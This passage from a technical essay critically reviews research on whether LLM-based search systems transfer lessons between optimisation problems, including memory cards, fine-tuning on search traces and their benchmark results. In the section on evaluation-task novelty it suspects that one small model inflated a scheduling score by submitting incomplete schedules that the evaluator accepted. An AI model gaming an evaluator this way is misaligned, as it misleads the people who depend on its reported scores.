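*Learning-to-learn non-convex piecewise-Lipschitz functions* (2021) shows how similarity between tasks affects the number of problems a learner needs. Its method uses earlier tasks to learn a good starting point for an algorithm. The method helped after ten training tasks on a collection of handwritten characters, but after just one on artificial data, probably because the artificial tasks were extremely similar.

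Similarity also affects what should count as a separate problem. Packing 26, 27 and 28 circles are formally three problems, but trying symmetry first is probably about equally useful for all three. Miller shows how much treating related items as independent can understate uncertainty, using a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, while allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34.

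In some collections, n could be any of several numbers. *AgentMercury* (2026) used 3,200 business tasks for training, but they come from 2,313 environments and use 93 combinations of services. If the value of a lesson depends mainly on the services, n is closer to 93 than to 3,200.

### Baxter's model of learning from many tasks

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) separates the number of tasks from the number of examples in a much more general setting. Baxter asked when a learner can acquire a useful bias, meaning a restriction on which solutions it considers. This restriction is a hypothesis space H, a set of rules from which the learner picks one for each task. A small H makes learning fast, but only if it contains a good rule.

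With one task, learning a bias is the same as solving the task, because the best H contains only the solution. In the circle run, that H would contain only the record packing, which is useless for a kernel. A learner scored on one problem does no better by learning a general principle than by learning the answer itself.

Baxter therefore places the learner in an "environment", which is a probability distribution Q over tasks. The learner draws n tasks from Q and m examples of each task, then chooses H from a family of hypothesis spaces. For instance, each task might be to recognise one handwritten character. Correcting small rotations before doing anything else would be a good bias for all of them. A good H has a small value of

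er_Q(H) = E[min er_P(h)],

where er_P(h) is the error of rule h on task P, the minimum is over the rules in H, and E is the average over tasks drawn from Q.

The learner can't calculate this directly, but it can find the rule in H that fits the examples of each task best and average the errors. Baxter proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value exceeds this measured average by at most ε, for every H in the family, if

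n ≥ (256/ε²) ln(8C/δ) and m ≥ (256/(nε²)) ln(8Cₙ/δ),

and both n and m are at least 64/ε². C and Cₙ measure how rich the family is.

The condition on the number of tasks, n, doesn't depend on the number of examples per task, m, so extra examples can't make up for having too few tasks. But more tasks can reduce the number of examples needed from each. Suppose the learner uses a network with W adjustable weights to find k features that are useful for all the tasks. The required number of examples per task then grows like k + W/n. With k = 10 and W = 10,000, and ignoring constants, a single task needs 10,010 examples, while 100 tasks need 110 each.

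*Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) proves that, for one class of problems with k features, k + 2 examples per task suffice if there are enough tasks, while k + 1 never suffice.

Baxter's conditions are sufficient, but they may be far from necessary. For ε = 0.1, they require at least 6,400 tasks, yet Baxter reports an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters worked on about 2,600 new ones. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a system that learns from one problem, but it doesn't prove that such a system can't learn anything general.

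The guarantee also depends on assumptions that discovery systems don't meet. The old and new tasks must be random draws from the same distribution, and the examples must be random draws from each task, whereas a discovery system chooses its own attempts. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average error across new tasks. An average error of 0.1 still allows an error of 0.5 or more on up to a fifth of new tasks, so negative transfer remains possible. Baxter leaves open how to tell which tasks are related and cites evidence that grouping too many together can hurt.

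Training language models on optimisation problems provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Forge* (2026) compares training on ten kinds of task with training on three, using about the same total amount of data. The average score on other kinds of test was 53.6 with ten and 53.0 with three. This difference is small, though the paper calls the finding striking.

### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) make no assumption about which problems will come up. They treat every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates as equally likely, and show that any two search methods then perform equally well on average after the same number of distinct evaluations. Even a method that moves towards worse scores does as well as one that moves towards better ones. If a method beats random search on some of these problems, it must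 do worse on average on the rest, and they warn against generalising from results on a few sample problems.

But in most of these imaginary problems, similar candidates have unrelated scores. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. Practical classes of problems are unlikely to have this property. In circle packing, for example, moving a circle slightly usually changes the best total very little, and shuffling would destroy that pattern. For problems with continuous variables, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that such theorems fail except in a few extreme cases. So transfer between real problems is possible, but it requires shared structure. Wolpert and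 Macready add that the search method also has to reflect that structure.

### Large problems, pretrained models and chosen problems

A large problem may contain many smaller ones. Training a competitive language model, for example, involves choosing data, designing an optimiser and writing kernels. Even instances of a narrower problem can need different treatment. *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization using LLMs* (2026) lists several methods that develop separate heuristics for different groups of instances. Variety within one problem can also help training. In the one-example experiments, Li and colleagues got better results by training on an artificial problem that combined several subjects than on any single natural problem.

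This objection raises the effective number of problems, but usually not to the number of subproblems. Suppose half of the variance between problems comes from features that all the subproblems share, such as the evaluator, and half from features of each subproblem. With τ = 1, spreading the 10,000 attempts over 25 subproblems gives a standard error of

√(0.5 + 0.5/25 + 4/10,000) ≈ 0.72.

That is better than 1.0 but much worse than the 0.28 from 25 separate problems. The system also benefits only if it records which subproblem each attempt was about.

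Testing on new instances doesn't remove the shared part. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues, 2026) searched for faster formulations of eight problems, such as scheduling cars on an assembly line, and measured the speed on instances that the search hadn't used. The paper lists breaking symmetries as one of the standard reformulations. As with AlphaEvolve's kernels, a speedup on those instances shows only that the solution generalises within its own problem.

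A different objection is that a pretrained language model has already seen a huge number of problems. It doesn't need to learn from a circle problem that symmetry can be useful, so a run may only have to select among habits the model already has. If a habit helps almost everywhere, such as writing programs that finish on time, its τ is small and one problem can be enough to select it. This may explain the gains on two other problems from ThetaEvolve's circle-trained model.

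When a habit's value varies a lot, earlier experience is a reason to learn less from a single run. Suppose the model's estimate from training for the general effect of trying symmetry first is about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the circle run then shows a benefit of 2. If τ = 1 and all the quantities are normally distributed, the best new estimate is 2 × 0.09/(0.09 + 1) ≈ 0.17. A system that took the circle result at face value would estimate 2, ignoring the broader experience from training.

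Finally, real problems aren't random draws. People often move from one problem to a similar one, which can make a single run much more useful than the formula suggests. On the next problem, the habit's value is μ plus that problem's own deviation, so even perfect knowledge of μ leaves an error of τ. With τ = 1, predicting this value from the average over 25 unrelated problems gives a typical error of √(1 + 0.08) ≈ 1.04. If the new problem's deviation has a correlation of 0.9 with the one for circles, predicting from the long circle run gives an error of √(2 × 0.1 + 4/10,000) ≈ 0.45. For 27 circles, a system should therefore use what it learned from 26 circles rather than an average over many unrelated problems.

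People also prefer problems with fast, exact evaluators, which can make the evidence misleading. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes a similar mismatch for AI agents, which are trained on a narrow set of tasks but used on a much broader and changing set. Suppose a habit has a benefit of 1 on problems with fast evaluators and 0 on all others. A thousand fast problems would give a very precise estimate of 1, but the benefit for an experiment that takes a week would be 0. A few slow problems could reveal this error, while more fast ones would only make the estimate look more certain.

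## Writing down lessons for use on later problems

The best program from one run is easy to save, but it is rarely what is needed for the next problem. To improve from problem to problem, a system has to save something more general, and written lessons are the easiest thing to try. Anyone building a store of lessons has to choose what to save, how general to make it, how to find the right lessons for a new problem, and how strongly those lessons should constrain the next search.

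Choosing how general to make a saved lesson involves a trade-off. In the toy run, the largest gain came from finding the radii with a linear program, and the system could save that lesson at several levels of generality.

| What it saves | Where it might help |
|---|---|
| The code of s₆ | Packing 27 circles |
| Once the centres are fixed, find the radii with a linear program | Packing circles into other shapes |
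| If some variables are easy to solve exactly once the others are fixed, search only over the others | Many optimisation problems, including some without geometry |
| Make use of the problem's structure | Everywhere, but any capable model knows it already |

A memory card holds one lesson, its source, and the conditions under which it applies. The source lets someone check the lesson later. The conditions should keep the system from putting 11 points in hexagonal rows just because that worked for 26 circles.

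### From a finished run to a card

Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMem*, added a store of cards to GigaEvo, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. EvoMem writes its cards after a run has finished, in four steps:

1. It collects the valid programs, each with the list of changes that the model made and, where available, the model's reasons.
2. A language model decides whether each change is a new idea, a revision of an earlier one, or the same idea in other words. An average run yields about 100 ideas.
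3. A filter favours ideas that have a clear first appearance, improved on the best parent and rarely led to worse descendants. It also looks for one further sign of value, such as a better result than other children of the same parent. About 13 ideas per run enter the store.
4. The system compares each new idea with the existing cards and merges two cards only if they describe the same mechanism. In doubtful cases it keeps both.

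A card for the linear program might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Lesson | Once the centres are fixed, find the radii with a linear program |
| Source task | Pack 26 circles in a unit square, maximising the sum of the radii |
| Explanation | The no-overlap rules are linear in the radii, so a solver finds the best radii exactly |
| Evidence | Program s₁, made from s₀; the score rose from 0.96 to 1.70 |
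| Later use | None yet |

EvoMem's format has no separate field for when a lesson applies, so the model has to infer this from the source task and the explanation.

On a new problem, EvoMem looks for cards before every proposal. A language model first picks the earlier tasks that seem relevant. The system then searches the cards from those tasks by keyword and by similarity of meaning, and adds at most three to the prompt as advice. Nothing else in the search changes, so a bad card can waste an attempt but can't add a bad program to the database. Writing the cards uses less than a tenth as many input tokens as the run itself.

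The filter doesn't tune the parent's numerical values before it credits the child's new idea, so some cards may attribute a gain to the idea when it came from tuning. EvoMem also learns only from changes that worked.

### What the cards gained

Volkov and colleagues collected cards from geometry problems, question answering, numerical code and GPU kernels, then tested them on problems of the same kinds. For each test, they removed the cards that came from that benchmark. Higher scores in the table are better. The speedup is how many candidates the run without cards took to reach its best score, divided by how many the run with cards took to reach the same score.

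| Benchmark | Score without cards | Score with cards | Average gain | Average speedup (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 circles | 2.787 | 2.929 | 5.2% | 9.3 (3.3 to 22) |
| 26 circles | 2.422 | 2.558 | 5.9% | 5.1 (0.3 to 9) |
| Heilbronn problem | 0.0304 | 0.0315 | 3.9% | 6.0 (0.3 to 16) |
| Kissing number, 12 dimensions | 840 | 840 | 0% | 6.8 (6.2 to 7.4) |
| Hexagon packing | −4.342 | −4.180 | 3.7% | 5.8 (0.8 to 12.5) |
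| HoVer (question answering) | 0.790 | 0.808 | 2.4% | 2.7 (1.9 to 3.5) |
| HotpotQA (question answering) | 0.539 | 0.602 | 11.8% | 5.8 (1.3 to 12) |
| AlgoTune (numerical routines) | 461.5 | 495.4 | 7.9% | 8.6 (0.8 to 16) |
| KernelBench (GPU kernels) | 2.49 | 2.70 | 16.9% | 3.4 (0.05 to 9) |

Across the nine benchmarks, the average gain was 6.4 percent and the average speedup was 5.9. The worst case was a speedup of 0.05 on KernelBench, meaning the run with cards needed 20 times as many candidates.

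Averaging the speedup ratios overstates the benefit of cards. Suppose two identical systems each need either 10 or 100 candidates, with equal probability. The speedup is then 1, 1, 10 or 0.1, which averages about 3 even though neither system is faster. On five of the nine benchmarks, at least one run with cards was slower than its partner. On HoVer, AlgoTune and the kissing number, the average lies exactly halfway between the extremes, as it would with only two pairs of runs. The evidence is better for the 32 circles, where every run with cards was at least three times as fast. No run with cards ended with a lower score than its partner on any benchmark.

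On the kissing number, the runs with cards clearly reached the same result faster. On the other benchmarks, they had better scores after a fixed number of attempts, but the runs without cards might have reached those scores later. That is likely for the 26 circles, where the average with cards was 2.558. Gideoni and colleagues reached 2.632 with 2,000 independent samples, while most EvoMem runs made only about 240 proposals. Showing that cards lead to better final results would require continuing the runs without cards until they stopped improving.

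### Where the speedup came from

A card can help only if the model acts on it, and the model seldom did. Volkov and colleagues used an automated audit to check whether each new program had introduced or clearly strengthened the ideas on its cards. Programs did so for 4.05 percent of the retrieved cards, compared with 0.25 percent when the system drew cards at random from the same store. Only 136 of 1,442 programs used at least one retrieved card.

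A large speedup is possible even with low uptake. Descendants inherit good ideas, and Pelleriti and colleagues traced short lines of descent, so one or two cards at the right moment could change a run. The audit also didn't count a card if the parent already contained its idea.

The comparison with random cards shows that retrieval finds relevant ideas, but it doesn't show that the cards caused the model to use those ideas. A model packing circles is more likely to think of a linear program than of a trick for GPU kernels, whether or not a card suggests it. A builder could test for this by hiding the retrieved cards in a random half of the prompts and comparing how often their ideas appear with and without the cards.

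Low uptake also undermines EvoMem's own record of which cards work. After each proposal, the system credits every card in the prompt with

Δf = f(child) − max f(parents),

and keeps the median for each card. If the model ignores about 96 percent of the cards it sees, nearly all of these differences come from changes that had nothing to do with the card. A builder should credit a card only when the new program used it.

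Proposals with cards were valid more often than other proposals in the same runs (47.9 percent compared with 40.2 percent), so some of the benefit may come from know-how about writing code that works. But a relative increase of 19 percent in valid candidates is too small to make a search five times as fast.

The ablation covers only the 32-circle problem, with five runs per version. It measures final score, not speed, so it can't directly explain the speedup. The last column shows how much of the gap between the average score without cards and the best known score (2.937) each version closed.

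| What the prompt contained | Average score | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| No cards | 2.815 | 0% |
| Random cards | 2.822 | 6% |
| Retrieved cards, without the full ranking procedure | 2.838 | 19% |
| Cards chosen without first picking relevant tasks | 2.871 | 46% |
| Generic advice | 2.881 | 54% |
| Full EvoMem | 2.934 | 97% |

Generic advice produced more than half of the full system's improvement, so much of that improvement may not require lessons from earlier problems. The full system did better than generic advice, and much more consistently. But with five runs of each, a gap this large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time if the two versions were equally good.

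The choice of problem also makes the cards look more useful than they are. One of the source problems was packing 26 circles, and the exclusion rule apparently did not remove those cards for the test on 32. Likewise, the kissing number in 11 dimensions was a source for the test in 12. The test on 26 circles is better evidence of transfer between different problems, because no other circle packing was among the sources. Its average gain was about the same as for 32 circles, but the speedup was smaller and less reliable. In one example, the model replaced a fixed grid of circles using an idea from a card for a problem like Heilbronn's, which was to spread points apart with simulated repulsive forces.

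### Code or principles

Starting from a finished program saves more work than starting from a written principle, if the program suits the new problem. In *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) compared the two on routing problems. Their systems design a heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides a larger solver. One kind of search evolves code and passes its final program to the next search. The other evolves written design principles, writes code only to test them, and passes on its final principles. The next search includes the program or principles in every prompt as inspiration.

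The table shows the percentage gap to the best result on problems with 500 locations, before and after adding the earlier lessons (lower is better). In most tests, the lessons came from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The new problems involved delivery vehicles with limited capacity, routes that needn't return to the depot, or a limit on route length. In the first row, the lessons instead came from the same problem with another kind of solver.

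| New problem | Code, evolutionary search | Principles, evolutionary search | Code, tree search | Principles, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 11.33 → 10.97 | 5.93 → 12.50 | 6.69 → 7.77 | 4.87 → 6.78 |
| Limited capacity | 8.82 → 11.81 | 5.59 → 7.53 | 8.83 → 13.06 | 6.19 → 7.15 |
| Open routes | 12.11 → 25.45 | 6.70 → 8.46 | 8.99 → 10.88 | 6.92 → 3.57 |
| Limited length | 8.41 → 9.08 | 3.87 → 3.75 | 9.18 → 7.95 | 9.06 → 7.18 |

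Transfer usually hurt. Including the smaller problems, earlier code improved the result in 10 of 24 comparisons and earlier principles in 9 of 24. The principles did less damage, however. On the three delivery problems, code widened the gap by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while principles narrowed it by 0.4. That narrowing came entirely from the large gain on open routes with tree search. These figures measure the final result, not speed. The principles also came from a different kind of search, which already did better without any transfer, so the comparison isn't purely between code and text.

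Nguyen and colleagues explain the trade-off with two bounds. Let D be a set of n training instances of a problem, p the program that a code search selects, and K the principles that a knowledge search selects. With losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss on new instances exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

√(I(p; D) / 2n) for the code search, and

δ + √(I(K; D) / 2n) for the knowledge search.

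The mutual information I measures how much the selected result depends on the particular training instances. A short principle can usually encode less of their accidental detail than a long program can. The bound for principles also includes δ, the most that can be lost by replacing a program with a standard implementation of its principle. Suppose n = 100, I(p; D) = 8 and I(K; D) = 2. The bounds are then 0.2 for code and δ + 0.1 for principles, so the bound for principles is lower only if δ is below 0.1. The principle "Leave a small safety margin" would have a large δ if the results depended heavily on how small the margin is. These bounds concern new instances of the same problem, so they support using principles on other problems only by analogy.

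Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoEvo*, favour code over descriptions of strategy. When they restarted a travelling salesman search from the best program of an earlier run, the average tour shortened from 4.961 to 4.808. But both runs were on the same problem, and the comparison was with a default program, not a written lesson.

AlgoEvo, an agent that designs algorithms, also keeps written lessons, and these were tested on a different problem from the one that produced them. Lessons from a single-rule version of vehicle routing reduced the average cost from 10.31 to 9.82 on a version with three interacting rules. With three seeds and standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.64, this difference could easily be due to chance. The lessons may also have only helped AlgoEvo reach good solutions sooner, because it reached 8.86 on the same problem in its main experiments. In the other transfer test,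 the average rose by 4.7 percent, but the standard deviation was about 40 percent of the average.

### Conditions and failures

A lesson recorded without the conditions where it applies is easy to misuse. In *RefineEvo* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares each new heuristic with its parent and records the change, a recommendation, and when that recommendation applies. If the score fell noticeably, the model writes the record as a warning.

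Within a single problem, both the conditions and the warnings helped. On a standard set of travelling salesman problems, the full system's tours were 11.5 percent longer than the best ones. The gap was 14.3 percent when the system ignored the conditions, 13.9 percent without warnings, 12.9 percent without positive lessons, and 15.9 percent with no lessons at all. Lessons from failures seem at least as useful as lessons from successes, which is a reason to save them too.

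Wu and colleagues then started searches with the lessons from one finished problem and turned off the recording of new lessons. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

| New problem | No lessons | Travelling salesman lessons | Knapsack lessons | Bin packing lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour of 100 cities, length (lower is better) | 8.687 | 8.602 | 8.813 | 8.657 |
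| Tour of 500 cities, length (lower is better) | 18.997 | 18.686 | 19.294 | 18.832 |
| Knapsack with 100 items, value (higher is better) | 40.659 | 40.666 | 40.668 | 40.660 |
| Bin packing with 5,000 items, excess bins (lower is better) | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.25% |

Lessons from the travelling salesman problem helped with bin packing about three-quarters as much as lessons from bin packing itself. But knapsack lessons made travelling salesman tours about 1.5 percent longer than using no lessons, which contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that earlier lessons consistently help. The table doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so the small differences may be noise.

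Bin packing gained more from lessons about tours than from lessons about knapsack, even though knapsack seems more closely related because it also involves fitting items into limited space. A system that picks lessons by comparing problem descriptions for similarity would probably choose the wrong source here.

Irrelevant lessons can be worse than none. When RefineEvo drew lessons at random from the current problem's own store, its tours of 100 cities averaged 8.742 in length, compared with 8.687 without lessons and 8.541 when it matched lessons by meaning. In EvoMem, random cards did no harm on average, possibly because it shows at most three cards and the model mostly ignored the random ones.

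AlgoEvo makes the situation part of the retrieval rule. It checks for conditions such as stagnation or a bottleneck in one component, and then scores each card e in the current situation q as

r̄(e, q) + c × √(2 ln N / n(e, q)).

Here r̄ is the average improvement that followed from the card in that situation, n is the number of times the system has used it there, N is the total number of uses, and c is a constant. A card with few uses gets a bonus, so the system keeps testing it. Qiu and colleagues wrote the list of situations by hand, so the system can miss kinds of trouble that aren't on it. Removing the whole experience store raised the cost by only 0.66 percent, less than the spread between seeds.

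### Sorting lessons by how widely they apply

Machine learning competitions make a good test because there are hundreds of them and many require similar methods. MLE-Bench is a set of 75 Kaggle competitions. An agent earns a medal if its score would have earned one against the human entrants. A smaller version, MLE-Bench Lite, has 22 competitions.

*Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) describes HASTE, an agent that sorts its lessons into three tiers. Its final store has five global lessons, 46 for domains such as images or text, and 108 for individual competitions. After each competition, a language model writes two to five lessons. Another model call decides whether to discard each lesson, keep it in the competition tier, or rewrite it for a wider tier without names or exact scores. If two lessons conflict, the system keeps both and adds conditions. For example, combining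 models helps when their predictions are not too strongly correlated, but can hurt when one model is much weaker.

HASTE won medals in nine of the 22 competitions on the first attempt. It then retried the other 13 with the global and domain lessons it had gathered by then and won eight more medals, which raised the medal rate from 40.9 to 77.3 percent. The lessons may not explain all of this gain. A second attempt without lessons would probably have won some medals too, and the rate could not fall because HASTE retried only the competitions in which it had not won a medal. Some domain lessons may also have come from the first attempt at the same competition. Three of the eight new medals were in competitions that HASTE had first failed with 50 lessons in the store, so it already had experience to draw on in those first attempts.

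Kim and colleagues also report that runs with lessons reached their best score sooner, in 7.8 iterations on average compared with 16.3 for first runs. But a run that gets stuck early also reaches its own best score quickly. EvoMem avoids this problem by measuring the time to reach the other run's best score.

In a separate test on eight competitions, Kim and colleagues varied which of the 159 lessons the agent saw.

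| Lessons in the prompt | Medals | Average score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, matching domain and same competition | 8 of 8 | 0.949 | 2.27 million |
| All 159 | 5 of 8 | 0.910 | 3.78 million |
| None | 5 of 8 | 0.893 | 1.86 million |

Showing the agent all the lessons doubled the output compared with showing it none, but won no extra medals. In a competition to detect toxic comments, the agent with all the lessons followed a recommendation to use a large model and repeatedly ran out of memory. It scored 0.981, below the 0.985 of the agent with no lessons.

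The perfect result for sorted lessons is less convincing. That agent could read notes from earlier attempts at the same competition, so the test mixes cross-problem learning with within-problem memory. The agent's eight scores also match, to three decimal places, the scores for those competitions in the main results, where HASTE had a second try at every competition it failed. If they are the same runs, the test compares HASTE's successful attempts with single attempts by the other systems.

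Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used far more source problems in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*. Before testing their agent, ML-Master 2.0, they had it collect lessons from 407 Kaggle competitions outside MLE-Bench. The agent keeps raw logs for the current phase of work, summaries of finished phases, and a separate store of lessons from finished competitions. For a new competition, it loads the lessons from every earlier one whose description is similar enough, as measured by the angle between the descriptions' embeddings.

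The agent won medals in 72.7 percent of MLE-Bench Lite competitions (16) with the store of lessons from other competitions, and in 54.5 percent (12) without it. Each version was run only once in this comparison, but the full agent's results varied little across three runs on competitions of this difficulty, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop. This is fairly good evidence that written lessons from many problems improve results within a fixed limit of 24 hours.

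### Which problems may serve as sources

Excluding the test competitions by name, as Zhu and colleagues did, may not be enough. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two contests in mathematical problem-solving for AI. The second builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal entries reuses code from the first contest's winner. A system tested on the first contest could therefore learn part of the answer from the second.

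Jin and colleagues use only sources that the test problem could not have influenced. They allow earlier editions of a contest, since a person entering the new edition could have studied them too, but exclude later editions and contests that reuse the test contest's solutions. They started with 160 competitions in 12 domains, held out one per domain for testing, and used the other 148 as sources. They also blocked web links that could lead to the test competitions. Leakage is still possible because the winning solutions may have been in the original training data of the language models that wrote or used the lessons.

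The lessons came from the notebooks and reports of human winners. The study therefore tests whether written lessons can help, not whether a system can extract them from its own runs. Each lesson has a trigger, an action and a reason. There were 148 sets of lessons about single competitions, 12 about domains, and 16 about diagnosing and fixing problems.

Each task's worst run scores 0 and its best scores 1. With all three types of lessons, the average score rose from 0.302 to 0.676. Results improved on all 12 tasks, significantly on 11. The 16 sets of lessons about fixing problems draw on every domain. Used alone, they reached 0.611, compared with 0.608 for the competition lessons and 0.595 for the domain lessons. General advice about finding mistakes was therefore about as useful as advice about similar competitions, which fits how well generic advice did in EvoMem's ablation.

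One task was to forecast the electricity use and production of customers with solar panels. The four source competitions in its domain covered COVID-19 cases, small businesses and retail sales, not energy. Without lessons, the agent often trained on recent values that would arrive two days too late in real use. In one such run, the error was 29 in the agent's own validation and 234 in the final test. One lesson from the small-business competition was to record the date on which each outside value became available. In a run where the agent followed this and related lessons, the validation error was slightly worse, at 32, but the final error was only 57. Over six runs, the average final error fell from 228 to 65. More time spent improving the misleading validation score wouldn't have fixed the mistake, so the lessons improved the final result rather than just helping the agent reach it sooner.

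### How strongly a lesson should bind

Jin and colleagues tried two ways of presenting the same lessons. The first put all of them in the prompt at the start. The second always included the domain lessons but listed only names and short descriptions for the rest, which the agent could open. The average scores were almost equal, at 0.673 and 0.676, but input tokens rose by 25 percent with the first method and by only 8 percent with the second. The better method varied between tasks.

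ShinkaEvolve's runs from another agent's solutions suggest that starting from old code constrains a search more than written advice does. The model can ignore advice, but a search given advice can still be much slower, as in the KernelBench run that needed 20 times as many candidates.

A system with several islands can limit this risk by showing cards on only half of them. If the cards are misleading, the other islands still search normally. Until programs start moving between islands, the builder can also compare results with and without cards on the new problem, without needing a second run.

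## Learning a better search method from many problems

A memory card adds a few lines to the model's prompt but doesn't change the model or the rules of the search, and in EvoMem the model made little use of those lines. A builder can instead train the model on searches from many problems, improve the search rules, or evolve one program that has to work on several problems. Training changes the model's weights, so the model can't leave a lesson unused as it can with a card, and a bad lesson can therefore do more harm.

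### Training a model on other searches

*Evolution Fine-Tuning* starts from 371 optimisation tasks, including 172 programming contest problems, 80 searches for a formula that fits data, 47 numerical routines to speed up, 35 heuristic contests and 28 mathematical problems. A model with 397 billion parameters searched for solutions with OpenEvolve, and the researchers saved each step. A step consists of the model's input (the task, the parent program, some earlier programs, their scores and the evaluator's feedback) and the program it wrote in response.

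The researchers removed steps with unreliable scores, steps that broke a working program, and very long steps, leaving 156,731. About 39 percent of these raised the score above the parent's, 19 percent left it unchanged, and 41 percent lowered it. They then fine-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 30,445 improving steps from 355 of the tasks. They wanted a model that proposes better edits on any problem, whereas TTT-Discover trains a model to solve the specific problem it is working on.

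To test this, they ran each model with and without the training in OpenEvolve, for 100 iterations on each of 22 evaluation tasks. The headline average gain of about 10 percent covers only the largest model and ten of the tasks. The table shows all four models on those ten tasks, with medians calculated from the published gains on single tasks.

| Parameters | Average gain | Median gain | Largest rise | Largest fall |
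|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.6% | 0.2% | 26 circles, 22.5% | Hadamard, 16.2% |
| 4 billion | 3.4% | 1.6% | Transaction scheduling, 74.3% | Hadamard, 62.0% |
| 8 billion | 3.2% | 2.0% | Hadamard, 10.9% | None |
| 9 billion | 10.2% | 1.9% | 26 circles, 65.1% | Balancing load across processors, 0.3% |

Circle packing accounts for 6.5 of the 10.2 points for the largest model. That model's packing improved from 1.17 to 1.94, still far below the 2.632 that Gideoni and colleagues reached with independent samples from a stronger model. The medians provide little evidence that larger models learn more from the training.

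The 4-billion-parameter model's gain on transaction scheduling is suspicious. Its score of 4,762 beats the 4,274 of the best proprietary model in the comparison. Oved and colleagues examined an evaluator for a task of this kind that accepted incomplete schedules, so the small model may have raised its score by submitting incomplete schedules.

Training made the two smallest models worse at the Hadamard task, a determinant problem like the one in ThetaEvolve's transfer test. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.384 without training but only 0.146 with it, barely above the starting program's 0.143. This looks like negative transfer, although the scores were published without any measure of variation between runs.

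Some of the gain plainly comes from learning to write programs that work. On six contest problems scored from 0 to 100, the smallest model averaged 0 without training and 6.1 with it. The average rose from 14.5 to 32.0 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 32.5 to 46.0 for the largest, but only from 24.2 to 24.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model. On a heuristic contest excluded from the table's average, three of the four untrained models scored zero, while all the trained models scored above zero.

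### How new the evaluation tasks were

Many evaluation tasks closely resemble problems in the training collection. The collection includes the third autocorrelation inequality, and the evaluation uses the first and second. The collection also includes one-dimensional convolution, a standard signal-processing operation, and the evaluation uses the two-dimensional version. Five of the six contest problems come from a newer release of the benchmark that supplied the 172 training problems.

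The four computer systems tasks, such as placing language models on GPUs, are a better test of distant transfer because they don't come from any of the training benchmarks. The trained models did better in 15 of 16 comparisons on these tasks, with a median gain of about 2 percent. Some gains are below 0.1 percent, but the pattern is reasonable evidence of a small benefit outside the training families.

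The researchers also found that increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 improved results by an average of 14.1 percent across three evaluation tasks. This fits the argument that the number of problems matters, but the amount of training data apparently grew too. *Forge*, which held the amount of data roughly constant, found a much smaller benefit from variety. Also, one of the three evaluation tasks was circle packing, where weak models have the most room to improve.

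### Whether copying a larger model is learning from experience

Every example used to train the small models was an edit by a model at least 40 times larger, so the small models may simply have learned some of its coding ability.

However, the evaluator's scores also mattered, because training on all of the larger model's edits made the smaller model worse. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.404 without training, 0.381 after training on only the edits that improved the score, and 0.492 after training on all of them. The last result is barely better than the starting program's 0.495.

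Imitation training cannot mark a step as a mistake, so a model that copies every step learns to make a program worse about as often as better. The model learned more from the failures when the researchers followed imitation training with a form of training that labels each step as good or bad. This second stage improved seven of eight results, across two model sizes and four measures, which agrees with RefineEvo's results for written warnings.

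Even the improving steps may teach little about search. The largest model rewrote a convolution program to use JAX instead of SciPy, and the researchers suspect that it did so because many training programs use JAX. If so, the model had gained programming know-how rather than a better search method. In a contest problem, the same model combined methods from recommender systems and numerical optimisation, while the untrained model kept to one standard method. A wider range of ideas is useful, but the example doesn't show that the model could predict which ones would work.

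Training another model on the same improving programs, without showing it the parents, scores or earlier attempts, would test whether the original model learned how to improve a given program. If the second model searched just as well, the original had only learned to write better programs. Training a small model on its own improving steps would show how much it can learn without a larger model to copy.

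The advantage nearly disappears when both versions then train on the target problem with an open reproduction of TTT-Discover. On the Erdős problem, the 8-billion-parameter model finished at 0.380956 without the earlier training and 0.380948 with it. That is a difference of about 0.002 percent, although the paper's text reports 3.2 percent. On packings of 26 and 32 circles, the two versions finished with identical scores.

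Ties on the circle problems aren't surprising, because both versions matched the best known results and had almost no room to improve. The earlier training may also have helped reach those results sooner, which final scores don't measure. Still, for anyone who can do a long training run on the target problem, these results give little reason to expect a better solution from training on 355 other problems first.

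### Learning from a model's own experiments

In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a model to do machine learning engineering, using its own experiments as well as a larger model's work. The model has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. The table shows how often it won a medal in MLE-Bench Lite after each stage of training.

| Latest stage of training | Medal rate |
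|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| Imitating general coding and tool use | 47.0% |
| Imitating larger models on machine learning and scientific tasks | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on its own experiments | 72.7% |

In the last stage, all the decisions between one experimental result and the next share a reward. It is −1 if the model's code crashes, −0.6 if there is nothing to score, −0.4 for a valid entry without a medal, 1 for bronze or silver, and 2 for gold. The reward rises by 0.2 if a valid entry is better than the model's previous one and falls by 0.2 if it is worse.

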